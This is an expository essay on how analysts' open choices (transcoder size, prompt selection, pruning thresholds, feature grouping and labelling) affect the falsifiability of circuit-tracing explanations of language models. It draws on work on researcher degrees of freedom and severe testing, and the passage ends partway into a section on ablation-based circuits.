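# Researcher degrees of freedom and falsifiability in circuit tracing

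## What is a circuit account, and what would make one falsifiable?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output on a particular input. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the internal computation of neural networks in terms people can understand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in March 2025. An analyst computes a diagram of the internal components that influenced the output, studies it, and writes an explanation in ordinary words, called a *circuit account*. The account describes which parts of the input activated which components, and how those components made the output more likely.

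A circuit account is an empirical claim about a model, so it can be false. But a person assembles it from a very large set of numbers, usually after seeing the output it has to explain. Psychologists and statisticians have studied a similar problem for more than a decade. A researcher with enough freedom in handling the data can fit a plausible explanation to almost any result.

### Features and the model that stands in for the original

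A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons, transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list, a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

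Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Interpretability researchers therefore look for *features*. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations that activates on some recognisable kind of input, such as the word "digital", or promotes some kind of output, such as words for sports.

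Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get their features from a *transcoder*, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using only a few features at a time. Training penalises both the reproduction error and the amount of feature activity. In their variant, the *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one they trained on a small 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

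Swapping the model's MLPs for the transcoder gives the *replacement model*, which only roughly matches the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on a varied set of prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and their most likely next tokens agreed in half of the cases. To get closer, they build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. It corrects the transcoder's errors on that prompt and holds the attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation terms at their values from the original model's run.

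The local version exactly reproduces the original model's output on its prompt. Because it is built to do this, the agreement is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local version to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Testing whether the mechanisms match requires disturbing both models and comparing their responses. The degree to which they respond alike is their *mechanistic faithfulness*.

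### An example: how a model writes "DAG"

The introductory example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with the single token "DAG". Because the organisation is invented, the model cannot simply have memorised its acronym.

To explain the completion, Ameisen and colleagues compute an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the tokens of the prompt, the transcoder's errors, and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source node *s* to a target node *t* has the weight

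A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two nodes in the local replacement model. The weight w adds up every linear route from source to target, whether it runs straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. To take invented numbers: if a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a feature that promotes D as the next letter, the edge between them is 2. If the same feature fired half as strongly, the edge would shrink to 1. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total clears its threshold. Within the local replacement model, then, the graph is an exact piece of bookkeeping.

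Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, far too many to read. An algorithm prunes the less influential nodes and edges, and the analyst then groups and labels what remains. For the acronym, the resulting diagram has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed into others that promote its first letter in the correct position, and these feed into a group labeled "say DAG", which raises the probability of the output. Each word group also has a direct edge to the output. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or to an N at the start of one, also raise the output's probability.

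The resulting circuit account is that the model picks up the initial of each remaining word, puts the letters in order, and outputs the token they spell. This account goes well beyond the arithmetic, because the graph contains numbers and connections, and a person supplied the words "initial" and "in order".

Any such account is limited by frozen attention. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally", continues for a sentence, and ends on a second "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally" through a known mechanism, in which certain attention heads look back for the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The attribution graph shows the name "Sally" promoting the output "Sally" but leaves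 out how the heads found the earlier "Aunt".

The same gap affects the acronym graph, in which the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesise that the word contributes mainly by shaping attention patterns, which the method does not trace. They may well be right, but the graph that prompted the hypothesis cannot be used to test it.

### How open choices produce false findings

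Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the decisions that a study leaves open and that researchers can settle after seeing the data, such as how many observations to collect, which to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. Their example is the treatment of outliers in reaction times. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, "too slow" could mean the slowest 2.5% of responses, the slowest 10%, or anything above a cut-off that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and a researcher could defend any of these definitions.

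A significance test at the conventional 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. A researcher who runs ten independent tests on pure noise and accepts any one success will get a significant result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Real analysis choices overlap, so Simmons and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate by simulation. They drew 15,000 random samples containing no effect and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

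| What the researcher leaves open | Share of samples with a false finding |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test on 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size together | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
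| All of these at once | 60.7% |

They also tried this in a small experiment with University of Pennsylvania undergraduates. Those who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than those who heard a control song, a statistically significant difference (p = .040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth. The published-style report included 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for father's age. The full report lists 34 students, a third song, about a dozen measures, and a significance check after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference is not significant (p = .33).

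Researchers can do this without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues attribute the behaviour to ambiguity about the best decision, combined with the wish to find a result. People who face an ambiguous choice tend to conclude, sincerely, that the right option is the one that gave the result they wanted.

A researcher can inflate the false-positive rate while running only one analysis, as Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths*. They distinguish a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best from one who runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. The second researcher can truthfully deny fishing, but the false-positive rate still rises because it depends on what the procedure would have done across all the data sets that could have occurred.

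Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when the questions concern health care or the military. If the predicted pattern appears only among men, the researcher can reason that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. One hypothesis has many possible statistical confirmations, and which one the researcher tests depends on the data.

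The weak influence of "National" in the acronym graph is a similar case. A strong path from the word to the output would have fit an account in which the model uses every word of the name. The path was weak, but frozen attention could explain that, as could the N already being in the prompt. Because the account fits either result, the observation does little to support it.

The percentages in the table do not carry over to circuit tracing. Circuit accounts generally do not rely on significance tests, and Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity matters much less where effects are large and measurement error is small. An analyst can rerun a prompt through the same model and get the same activations, which removes the noise that psychologists face when they test students. But the analyst still has to choose which parts of the graph to keep and what to call them, and those choices can bias the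 account towards the expected answer.

### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper had an older version of the same worry. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained any behaviour this way. Under the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child both feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue.

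Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that light from distant stars bends near the sun, and astronomers could look for the shift during an eclipse. Finding no shift would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper therefore held that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a *risky prediction*, one that would probably fail if the theory were false. How risky a prediction is depends on what people would have expected without the theory.

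In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also requires researchers to lay down "criteria of refutation" beforehand, so that everyone agrees which observations would count against the theory. According to the entry, he did not expect a single bad result to refute a theory in practice, since the observation itself may be faulty. On this view, an analyst whose prediction about a circuit fails can still attribute the failure to the transcoder's errors or the frozen attention, sometimes correctly.

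Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, turns Popper's idea into a matter of degree. Mayo (2024) holds that there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed a flaw in it, if there were one. That probability is the *severity* of the test. The minimum requirement in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) is that agreement between data and a hypothesis is not evidence for the hypothesis if the procedure would very likely have produced equally good agreement even if the hypothesis were false.

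The simulations above show that leaving analysis choices open makes a test less severe. When no effect exists, a single 5% test fixed in advance finds no significant effect 95 times in 100. With all four choices open, the procedure does so only about 39 times in 100, but the published p-value looks the same in both cases.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) apply severe testing to the study of neural networks in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They ask researchers to consider how likely a method would be to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, if it were absent. They suggest trying methods on systems whose design is already known, so that wrong answers can be recognized. They also want predictions to differ from those for rival mechanisms and from a sensible baseline, at minimum the prediction for an untrained model.

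This separates weak predictions about the acronym from strong ones. An analyst might predict that suppressing the "Digital" features will make "DAG" less likely. Almost any account of the completion implies that, including one in which the model assembles the whole acronym in a single step, so confirming the prediction would teach little. A better prediction is that suppressing "Digital" will weaken the features for D but leave the features for G, the initial of "Group", roughly unchanged. If the model handled the three letters as one unit, the G features should weaken too. This prediction can fail in a way that distinguishes the two accounts, provided the analyst has said beforehand how large a change in the G features would count as failure.

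### Where could someone catch a false account?

Ameisen and colleagues divide their procedure into four steps: breaking the model into components, describing the components, working out how they interact, and validating the result. They say that each step requires choices, some more principled than others. At which of these steps could someone discover that a circuit account is false?

Some steps can fail more visibly than others. If the decomposition is poor, whatever the transcoder misses appears in the graph as error nodes. The graph does not show whether the transcoder reproduces the right activations by the wrong mechanism. Nor does it show whether a feature's description is misleading, because the edge weights are the same whatever the analyst calls the features. The interactions are calculated exactly, but for the local replacement model rather than the original model. Validation can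 contradict the account most directly, because the analyst makes an *intervention*, changing a feature's activation inside the original model and recording what follows. How strong a test this is depends on what the analyst predicted and on how many of the earlier choices could still be changed when the result came in.

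## Which choices does the analyst make between the model and the diagram?

The analyst's first choices concern the transcoder, whose features become the nodes of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model. They also set the penalty on feature activity, which controls how many features are active at once. They aimed for a number in the low hundreds per token, after early trials of what gave interpretable results in their graph-viewing interface. Tuning features partly for readability is sensible when building a tool for people to read, but it makes a readable graph only weak evidence that the model itself computes in readable steps.

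The number of features in a transcoder affects how general each one is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. An analyst who chose a smaller transcoder would get broader features but capture less of the model's computation.

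The choice of transcoder changes the resulting graph. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder, in which each feature writes only to its own layer's output, gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. However, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it.

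### Which prompt, and which output?

Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on prompts where the computation does not depend mainly on attention, and they report many others where frozen attention made the graph essentially useless. For addition, they put "calc:" in front of the sum because the 18-layer model does much better with it, and they present the results from Claude 3.5 Haiku because its patterns are clearer. These choices are reasonable for a paper that introduces a method, but they mean that the published graphs are not a random sample of what the method produces.

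Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, report how they selected their examples. They built graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, had a language model rate how interesting each one was, examined the ten highest-rated by hand and presented two. In one, the model continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many features for rivers are active although the text never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was planning ahead. If a paper presented only this graph, readers could not tell whether it had been chosen from two graphs or a thousand.

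The analyst also decides which output to explain. Ameisen and colleagues measure a node's influence on the chosen output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probability. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an automated system for describing attribution graphs, traces back from the summed raw scores of the five most likely outputs. The choice matters when the model is undecided. The other graph that Patel and colleagues present comes from a sentence about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continues with "Animated". The graph's features fall into separate groups for several award categories. If an analyst traced back from "Animated" alone, pruning would probably remove most of the features for the other categories, and the diagram would no longer show that the model was undecided.

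### How pruning ranks the nodes

In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the pruning program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and removes the lowest-ranked ones.

1. Arrange the edge weights in a matrix with one row for each target node and one column for each source node.
2. Replace every weight by its absolute value.
3. Divide each row by its sum. The row for a node now gives the share of its input that comes from each source. Call this matrix A.
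4. Add up the paths of every length. A holds the direct paths, A² the paths through one intermediate node, A³ the paths through two, and so on. The total is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Read off each node's influence from the rows of B that belong to the output tokens, averaging them by the tokens' probabilities.
6. Sort the nodes by influence, add up their shares of the total from the top, and keep nodes until the sum reaches the pruning threshold. The default is 0.8.
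7. Score each remaining edge by its share in A times the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges up to 0.98 of the total.

The formula in step 4 works because influence only runs forward through the model, so no path can loop and the series I + A + A² + … ends. Multiplying that series by (I − A) gives I, so the series is the inverse of (I − A). Subtracting I removes the paths of length zero.

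Step 2 discards the signs, so a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it. Suppose three features feed an output, with weights of +3 from X, −3 from F and +4 from Y, and X is the only input to F. The absolute weights sum to 10, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. X has an influence of 0.6, made up of 0.3 directly and 0.3 through F, while Y has 0.4 and F has 0.3. But X raises the output by 3 directly and lowers it by 3 through F, so its net effect is zero, and the whole net increase of 4 comes from Y. At a threshold of 0.7, the program would keep X and drop Y.

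Ignoring signs is reasonable because, if positive and negative paths cancelled, the ranking could hide a suppressing feature that is essential to the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero. In the example, F would then have no influence on the output, and Y (4/7, or 0.57) would rank above X (3/7, or 0.43). Both rules are defensible, but they rank X and Y in opposite orders.

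The example is extreme, and on real graphs the absolute-value ranking carries useful information. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output or its activation. The measure ignored the direction of the change, so the test could not show whether the ranking distinguishes features that help an output from features that hinder it. The diagrams can still show signs. In the diagram for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative ones to "football".

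The three influences in the example add up to 1.3, because the path through F counts once for F and again for X. So a threshold of 0.8 does not mean the graph explains 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues offer that only as a very rough interpretation.

### Where the threshold falls

Suppose that an analyst traces the acronym "DAG" and finds five nodes with these invented shares of the total influence.

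| Node | Share of influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| say D as the next letter | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| say G as the last letter | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| acronyms of well-known organisations | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| an open bracket | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The published procedure keeps nodes as long as the running total does not exceed the threshold. At 0.7 the analyst sees two nodes, and at 0.8 three. In both cases the natural interpretation is that the model spells out initials. At 0.95 a fourth node appears, which supports a rival explanation that the model may be partly recalling a familiar acronym. An analyst working at the default would have no reason to consider this explanation, because the diagram would omit the fourth node.

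A smaller decision is whether to keep the node that would carry the total past the threshold. The published pseudocode leaves that node out, but its rule for edges keeps the corresponding edge. If nodes followed the edge rule, the fourth node would survive at 0.8. One extra node hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of small nodes, but it can matter in a heavily pruned graph, where single nodes carry large shares.

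Ameisen and colleagues show how the threshold affects a real graph for another acronym prompt. They measure the graph's quality by *completeness*, the share of the input to its nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from transcoder errors or pruned nodes. The share is weighted by each node's importance.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
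| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from a threshold of 0.95 to the default removes more than three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17, which is worthwhile for someone who has to read the graph. But completeness falls steadily, with no point where the graph clearly becomes inadequate, so these measurements don't determine where the analyst should stop pruning. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph to a manageable size. To judge which paths are important, a person already needs some idea of what the graph is supposed to show.

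### Settings in later papers

Other researchers have made different choices. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies planning in language models with circuit-tracer, an open-source program for building attribution graphs. The study limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that also accepts images. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, and Patel and colleagues both use Gemma-2-2B, a small text model from Google, but with different transcoders.

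| Work | Components | What stays in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | cross-layer transcoder features | nodes up to 0.8 of total influence, then edges up to 0.98 |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | transcoder features | at most 7,500 features, with further pruning by influence |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | per-layer transcoder features | edges above a fixed size |
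| Birardi and Paulo | cross-layer transcoder features | a threshold of 0.8 for nodes and 0.85 for edges, at most 5,000 features, then features up to 0.95 of influence |
| Patel and colleagues | per-layer transcoder features | nodes up to 0.7 of total influence in one experiment and 0.4 in two others |
| Arora and colleagues | the model's own MLP neurons | neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of the summed output scores |

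The same threshold can give graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues has 27 nodes, while the denser graphs of Patel and colleagues have about 585 features. The two studies use different models, transcoders and prompts, so a reader cannot tell from the threshold alone how much of a graph the analyst saw.

Unlike a cutoff based on share of total influence, a fixed minimum edge size treats two edges of equal size alike, even if one supplies half of its target feature's input and the other a negligible part. It also doesn't account for whether the target matters for the output.

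A program's default settings partly limit this freedom. Patel and colleagues leave all of circuit-tracer's hyperparameters at their defaults except the node threshold, so readers at least know that they did not adjust the others to suit each prompt. But wide use does not make a default better justified if it began as a judgement about readability.

### From features to boxes

Even a pruned graph often contains many features that do nearly the same job. Ameisen and colleagues group related features into a *supernode*, which the diagram shows as one box. On the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. One "Digital" box replaces them because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

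They group features into a supernode when the features fire in similar contexts, have similar links to input or output words, or have similar edges in the graph. They generally also want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Which criterion they use depends on what matters for their claim about the mechanism. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed to illustrate their claims. They call the grouping process "somewhat subjective".

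If a claim guides how an analyst groups features into boxes, the boxes are not independent evidence for that claim. An analyst who thinks the model reads "Digital" and "Analytics" separately has grounds to draw two boxes. Another, who suspects it treats "Digital Analytics" as one familiar phrase, could point to the features' similar contexts and draw one box, and each would see their own diagram as confirmation.

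The supernodes can also contain features that do not generally fit the label. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities, and one feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues accept such features if they share a facet relevant to the prompt. This is defensible, because a feature can play different roles on different prompts. But the analyst again judges what is relevant while looking at the output.

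Moving a feature between boxes also changes the arrows. The weight of an arrow between two supernodes is the average share of input that the source box supplies to the features in the target box, and features that draw more of their input from outside the target box count more. Suppose a source box supplies 0.6 of the input to one target feature and 0.1 of the input to another, and the two count equally. The arrow then has a weight of 0.35. If the analyst takes the second feature out of the target box, the weight rises to 0.6, although the model has not changed.

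The final diagram usually shows only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these smaller subgraphs are sufficient to explain the output, because they often leave out necessary but boring parts, such as features that indicate "this is a math problem". They also leave readers to judge whether the supernodes are coherent. Their reason for not measuring sufficiency is fair, since a complete diagram would be unreadable. But the circuit account then rests on a diagram that has no score, although the larger graph behind it has one.

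Birardi and Paulo report scores for one such diagram, for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The usual account is that the model first computes "Texas" and then uses that to produce the capital. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, a person annotated a graph for this prompt by grouping 21 features into five supernodes. The resulting subgraph has a completeness of 0.70. It scores 0.30 on a stricter measure, the share of the influence running all the way from the prompt to the output that passes through grouped features. The diagram may still describe the most interesting part of the computation, but most of the influence takes other routes.

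### Naming the features

The analyst gives each feature a label. This is often easy for features in the early layers, which fire on particular words, and in the late layers, which promote particular words. For features in the middle layers, Ameisen and colleagues look at the texts on which a feature fires, the outputs it promotes, and the other features it connects to. Using these connections risks circularity. If an analyst calls a feature "Texas" partly because it sits between "Dallas" and "say Austin", the analyst cannot then use the graph to confirm that the model passes through Texas between the two.

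Addition gave Ameisen and colleagues a way to check their feature labels. There are only 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could plot exactly when each feature fires. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labeling features from text examples alone. They had labeled one feature "sum ends in 5" because of what tended to follow it in the examples, but it fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They also had trouble distinguishing features that track rough size at different scales, and could not always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the data.

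Mislabelling a "6 + 9" feature as "sum ends in 5" changes the account of the computation as well as the feature's name. A "sum ends in 5" feature would also fire for 7 + 8 and would belong near the end of the computation, whereas a "6 + 9" feature belongs to an intermediate step that looks up the result for one pair of digits. The model needs such a step because a feature fires when the sum of its inputs is high enough. If one feature took the two numbers directly as input and fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its total input over those two problems would equal its total over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which involve the same four numbers. It would then have to fire for at least one of the latter two, whose answers are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and an account that mislabels the lookup features leaves out a step the model needs.

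In most domains nobody can list every possible input, and Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse their labels must be for the dozens of kinds of refusal feature in a model. Annotators usually label a component from the text near where it fires. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In later layers, an annotator reading a short snippet may not see what caused the activity.

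### Replacing hand grouping with rules

Grouping and naming by hand takes an hour or two for each graph, and the results depend on who does it. Birardi and Paulo propose a set of rules called *probe prompting* instead. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts with a similar structure and varied content. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program then records how strongly each feature fires on every token of every probe.

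The probes help to separate roles that look identical on one prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph fires on the word "is", so it might seem to detect that word. Across the probes it fires on "is", "the" and "as", always where the word "capital" is about to come. The program therefore names it "Say (capital)". It assigns roles by applying these rules in order and stopping at the first that fits:

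- A feature is a detector for a single word if at least 80% of its peaks fall on the same token and it has no other peak token on the probes where it is active.
- A feature is a "say X" feature if it sits in layer 7 or later, its peaks fall on function words such as "is" with a confidence of at least 0.90, and its highest peak on a function word exceeds its highest peak on a content word by at least half of its overall maximum.
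- A feature represents a relationship if its activity is spread widely over the text, with a sparsity score below 0.45.
- Of the remaining features, those in layer 3 or earlier count as single-word detectors by default, and most of the others count as concept features.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The program leaves out features that fit no rule and features whose role or name varies too much across the probes. On the Dallas prompt, it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

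The rules are explicit, but Birardi and Paulo had to choose the thresholds in them. They adjusted these repeatedly on a small set of pilot circuits, then froze them before the main experiments. Among their limitations, they list sensitivity to the thresholds as unmeasured, yet in an appendix they report moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% in either direction. Between 0.05% and 1.5% of features changed role, depending on the threshold. That is reassuring about the thresholds, though the test did not measure whether the experimental results would change. The number of roles is less secure, because when they used standard clustering methods to choose the number of kinds of feature, they got 8, 10 or 13 instead of four.

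Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to redirect the model's answer. For a pair of states, they suppressed the supernodes for the first state, amplified those for the second, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They ran similar tests on books, products and paintings. One control used the same number of random features, spread over the same layers, from outside the relevant supernodes. Another used the features with the highest influence in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labeled features. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the target answer appeared.

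| Domain | Supernodes, best setting for each pair | Supernodes, one fixed setting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8 | 31.4 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 77.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 41.7 | 23.5 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 18.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The gap between the supernodes and the controls is large, but part of it comes from the number of attempts. For each pair, the best-setting column reports the most successful of seven combinations of supernodes, with a search over steering strengths. The random control had the best of three draws and the same search, and the influence control had only the search. With one fixed setting, success on books falls from 77.8% to 6.7%. The supernodes still beat random features at the same fixed setting in every domain (31.4% to 4.6% for states, for example), so the labels are informative about what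 the features do. The headline figures are the success rates when an analyst can choose the setting after seeing the outcome.

The paper also gives a random success rate for states of 4.6% at the fixed setting, but 0.7% after choosing the best of three draws and searching over strengths. Picking the best of several results cannot lower the success rate if the scoring stays the same, so at least one figure must be wrong or use different scoring. The supernodes succeed far more often than random under either figure.

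Birardi and Paulo changed two more choices in the experiment after seeing results. They loosened the definition of success after checking by hand the outputs that a stricter rule had scored as failures. They judged that most of these were correct answers given a token late or in a different spelling, and they applied the new rule to every condition. They also revised the influence control. In an earlier version, the program applied the supernode labels to the most influential features and tried the different combinations, which succeeded for 63% to 82% of the states they tested. Without the labels and combinations, success fell to between 2% and 12%. They argue that the later version is fair because the control should not benefit from the labels it is meant to test. The argument is sound, but the change shows how much a method's apparent advantage can depend on the design of its control.

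They also compared their supernodes with the human ones for Dallas by trying to make the model answer "Austin" when starting from each of the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with their own supernodes, 38 with the human ones, and none when they shuffled the labels on the human features. The features to suppress always came from probe prompting, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand. The result supports both sets of labels but does not show which diagram is right, since the test hardly distinguishes a diagram with 21 features in five boxes from one with 458 in eight.

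### Grouping by clustering or by language model

Arora and colleagues group neurons by what they do across a set of prompts. For each neuron, they compute how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. Two neurons count as similar only if they are similar on both measures, and a clustering algorithm uses these similarities to divide the neurons into groups. A language model writes up to 20 candidate descriptions of each group, and the program keeps the one from which another model best predicts the group's scores. On supernodes that people had chosen for the Texas example, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.774 against 0.779), and the automatic descriptions of outputs scored better (0.812 against 0.648).

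The researchers still set the number of groups by hand, at 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice. They also chose the criteria for comparing clustering methods, which were whether groups were cohesive, whether their sizes were balanced, and whether they mixed neurons with opposite effects on the output. With 64 groups, the method they chose had the lowest rate of mixing, but another method produced more cohesive groups, so they had to judge which property mattered more.

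Automatic labels can be as imprecise as human ones. In the study of medical advice, one group of neurons is labeled "urgent medication reminders" in a table and "medical pronouns" in the text. Arora and colleagues switched the group off, which stopped the harmful answers, and they suggest that it is probably responsible for following instructions in general. An explanation based on either label would have given the group a role specific to medicine.

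Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features. It first describes each feature from five text examples and the outputs the feature promotes. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to those groups in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about 60 cents for a dense graph.

The evaluation compared automatic groups of features, called supernodes, with the groups in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, another language model saw the description of a supernode and had to pick its one member from a list of ten features. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups, 80.8% for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 22.1% for random groups. When the task was to pick out texts that activate the group, human and automatic groups scored almost the same (81.8% and 81.7%). These tests measure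 whether a group is coherent and its description fits, so a diagram could do well on both and still leave out the features that determined the model's answer.

The better evidence on that point is a test on 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. The intermediate step was a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. The program found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained the relevant features but the program had not grouped them. In the third, the graph contained no relevant features. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew the answers in advance, and the test does not show how often the program would produce a convincing intermediate step where the model has none. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found that the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

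The instructions to GPT-5 mini also contain some of the analyst's judgements. GPT-5 mini receives the original prompt and the three most likely outputs when it groups the features. The instructions tell it to choose whatever level of detail best explains the specific output, leave out features that are not clearly connected to the prompt or the output, and discard nearly all groups that describe grammar or sentence structure. These instructions help produce a readable diagram, but if the traced model had reached its answer through a grammatical cue, the program would probably remove the evidence. Patel and colleagues guard against one kind of fitting by requiring that group names come from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt or output.

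They present the tool as a way to generate hypotheses, and these biases are tolerable for that purpose. Anyone who uses it, or either of the other automatic methods, still chooses the model components, the prompts and the pruning threshold. The people who wrote the program have already made other choices, about roles, numbers of groups or instructions. But all these choices are in a file before the analyst opens a new graph, so another researcher can run the same file on the same prompt, change one setting at a time, and see whether the account still holds.

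## How much do explanations change when defensible choices change?

Researchers can measure how much a conclusion depends on defensible choices by repeating the analysis under many settings and comparing the results. Most of the evidence comes from an older kind of circuit, whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs instead of features. To find such a circuit, researchers collect many prompts that pose the same task, and a program keeps only the connections, or *edges*, that matter for the model's answers. The program tests each edge by *ablation*, replacing the signal along it with an uninformative one, and measures how much the output changes.

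### The same circuit can score above 100% or below zero

In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small for a task called indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". Wang and colleagues reported that 87% of the right name's lead over the wrong one remained after they ablated everything outside the circuit.

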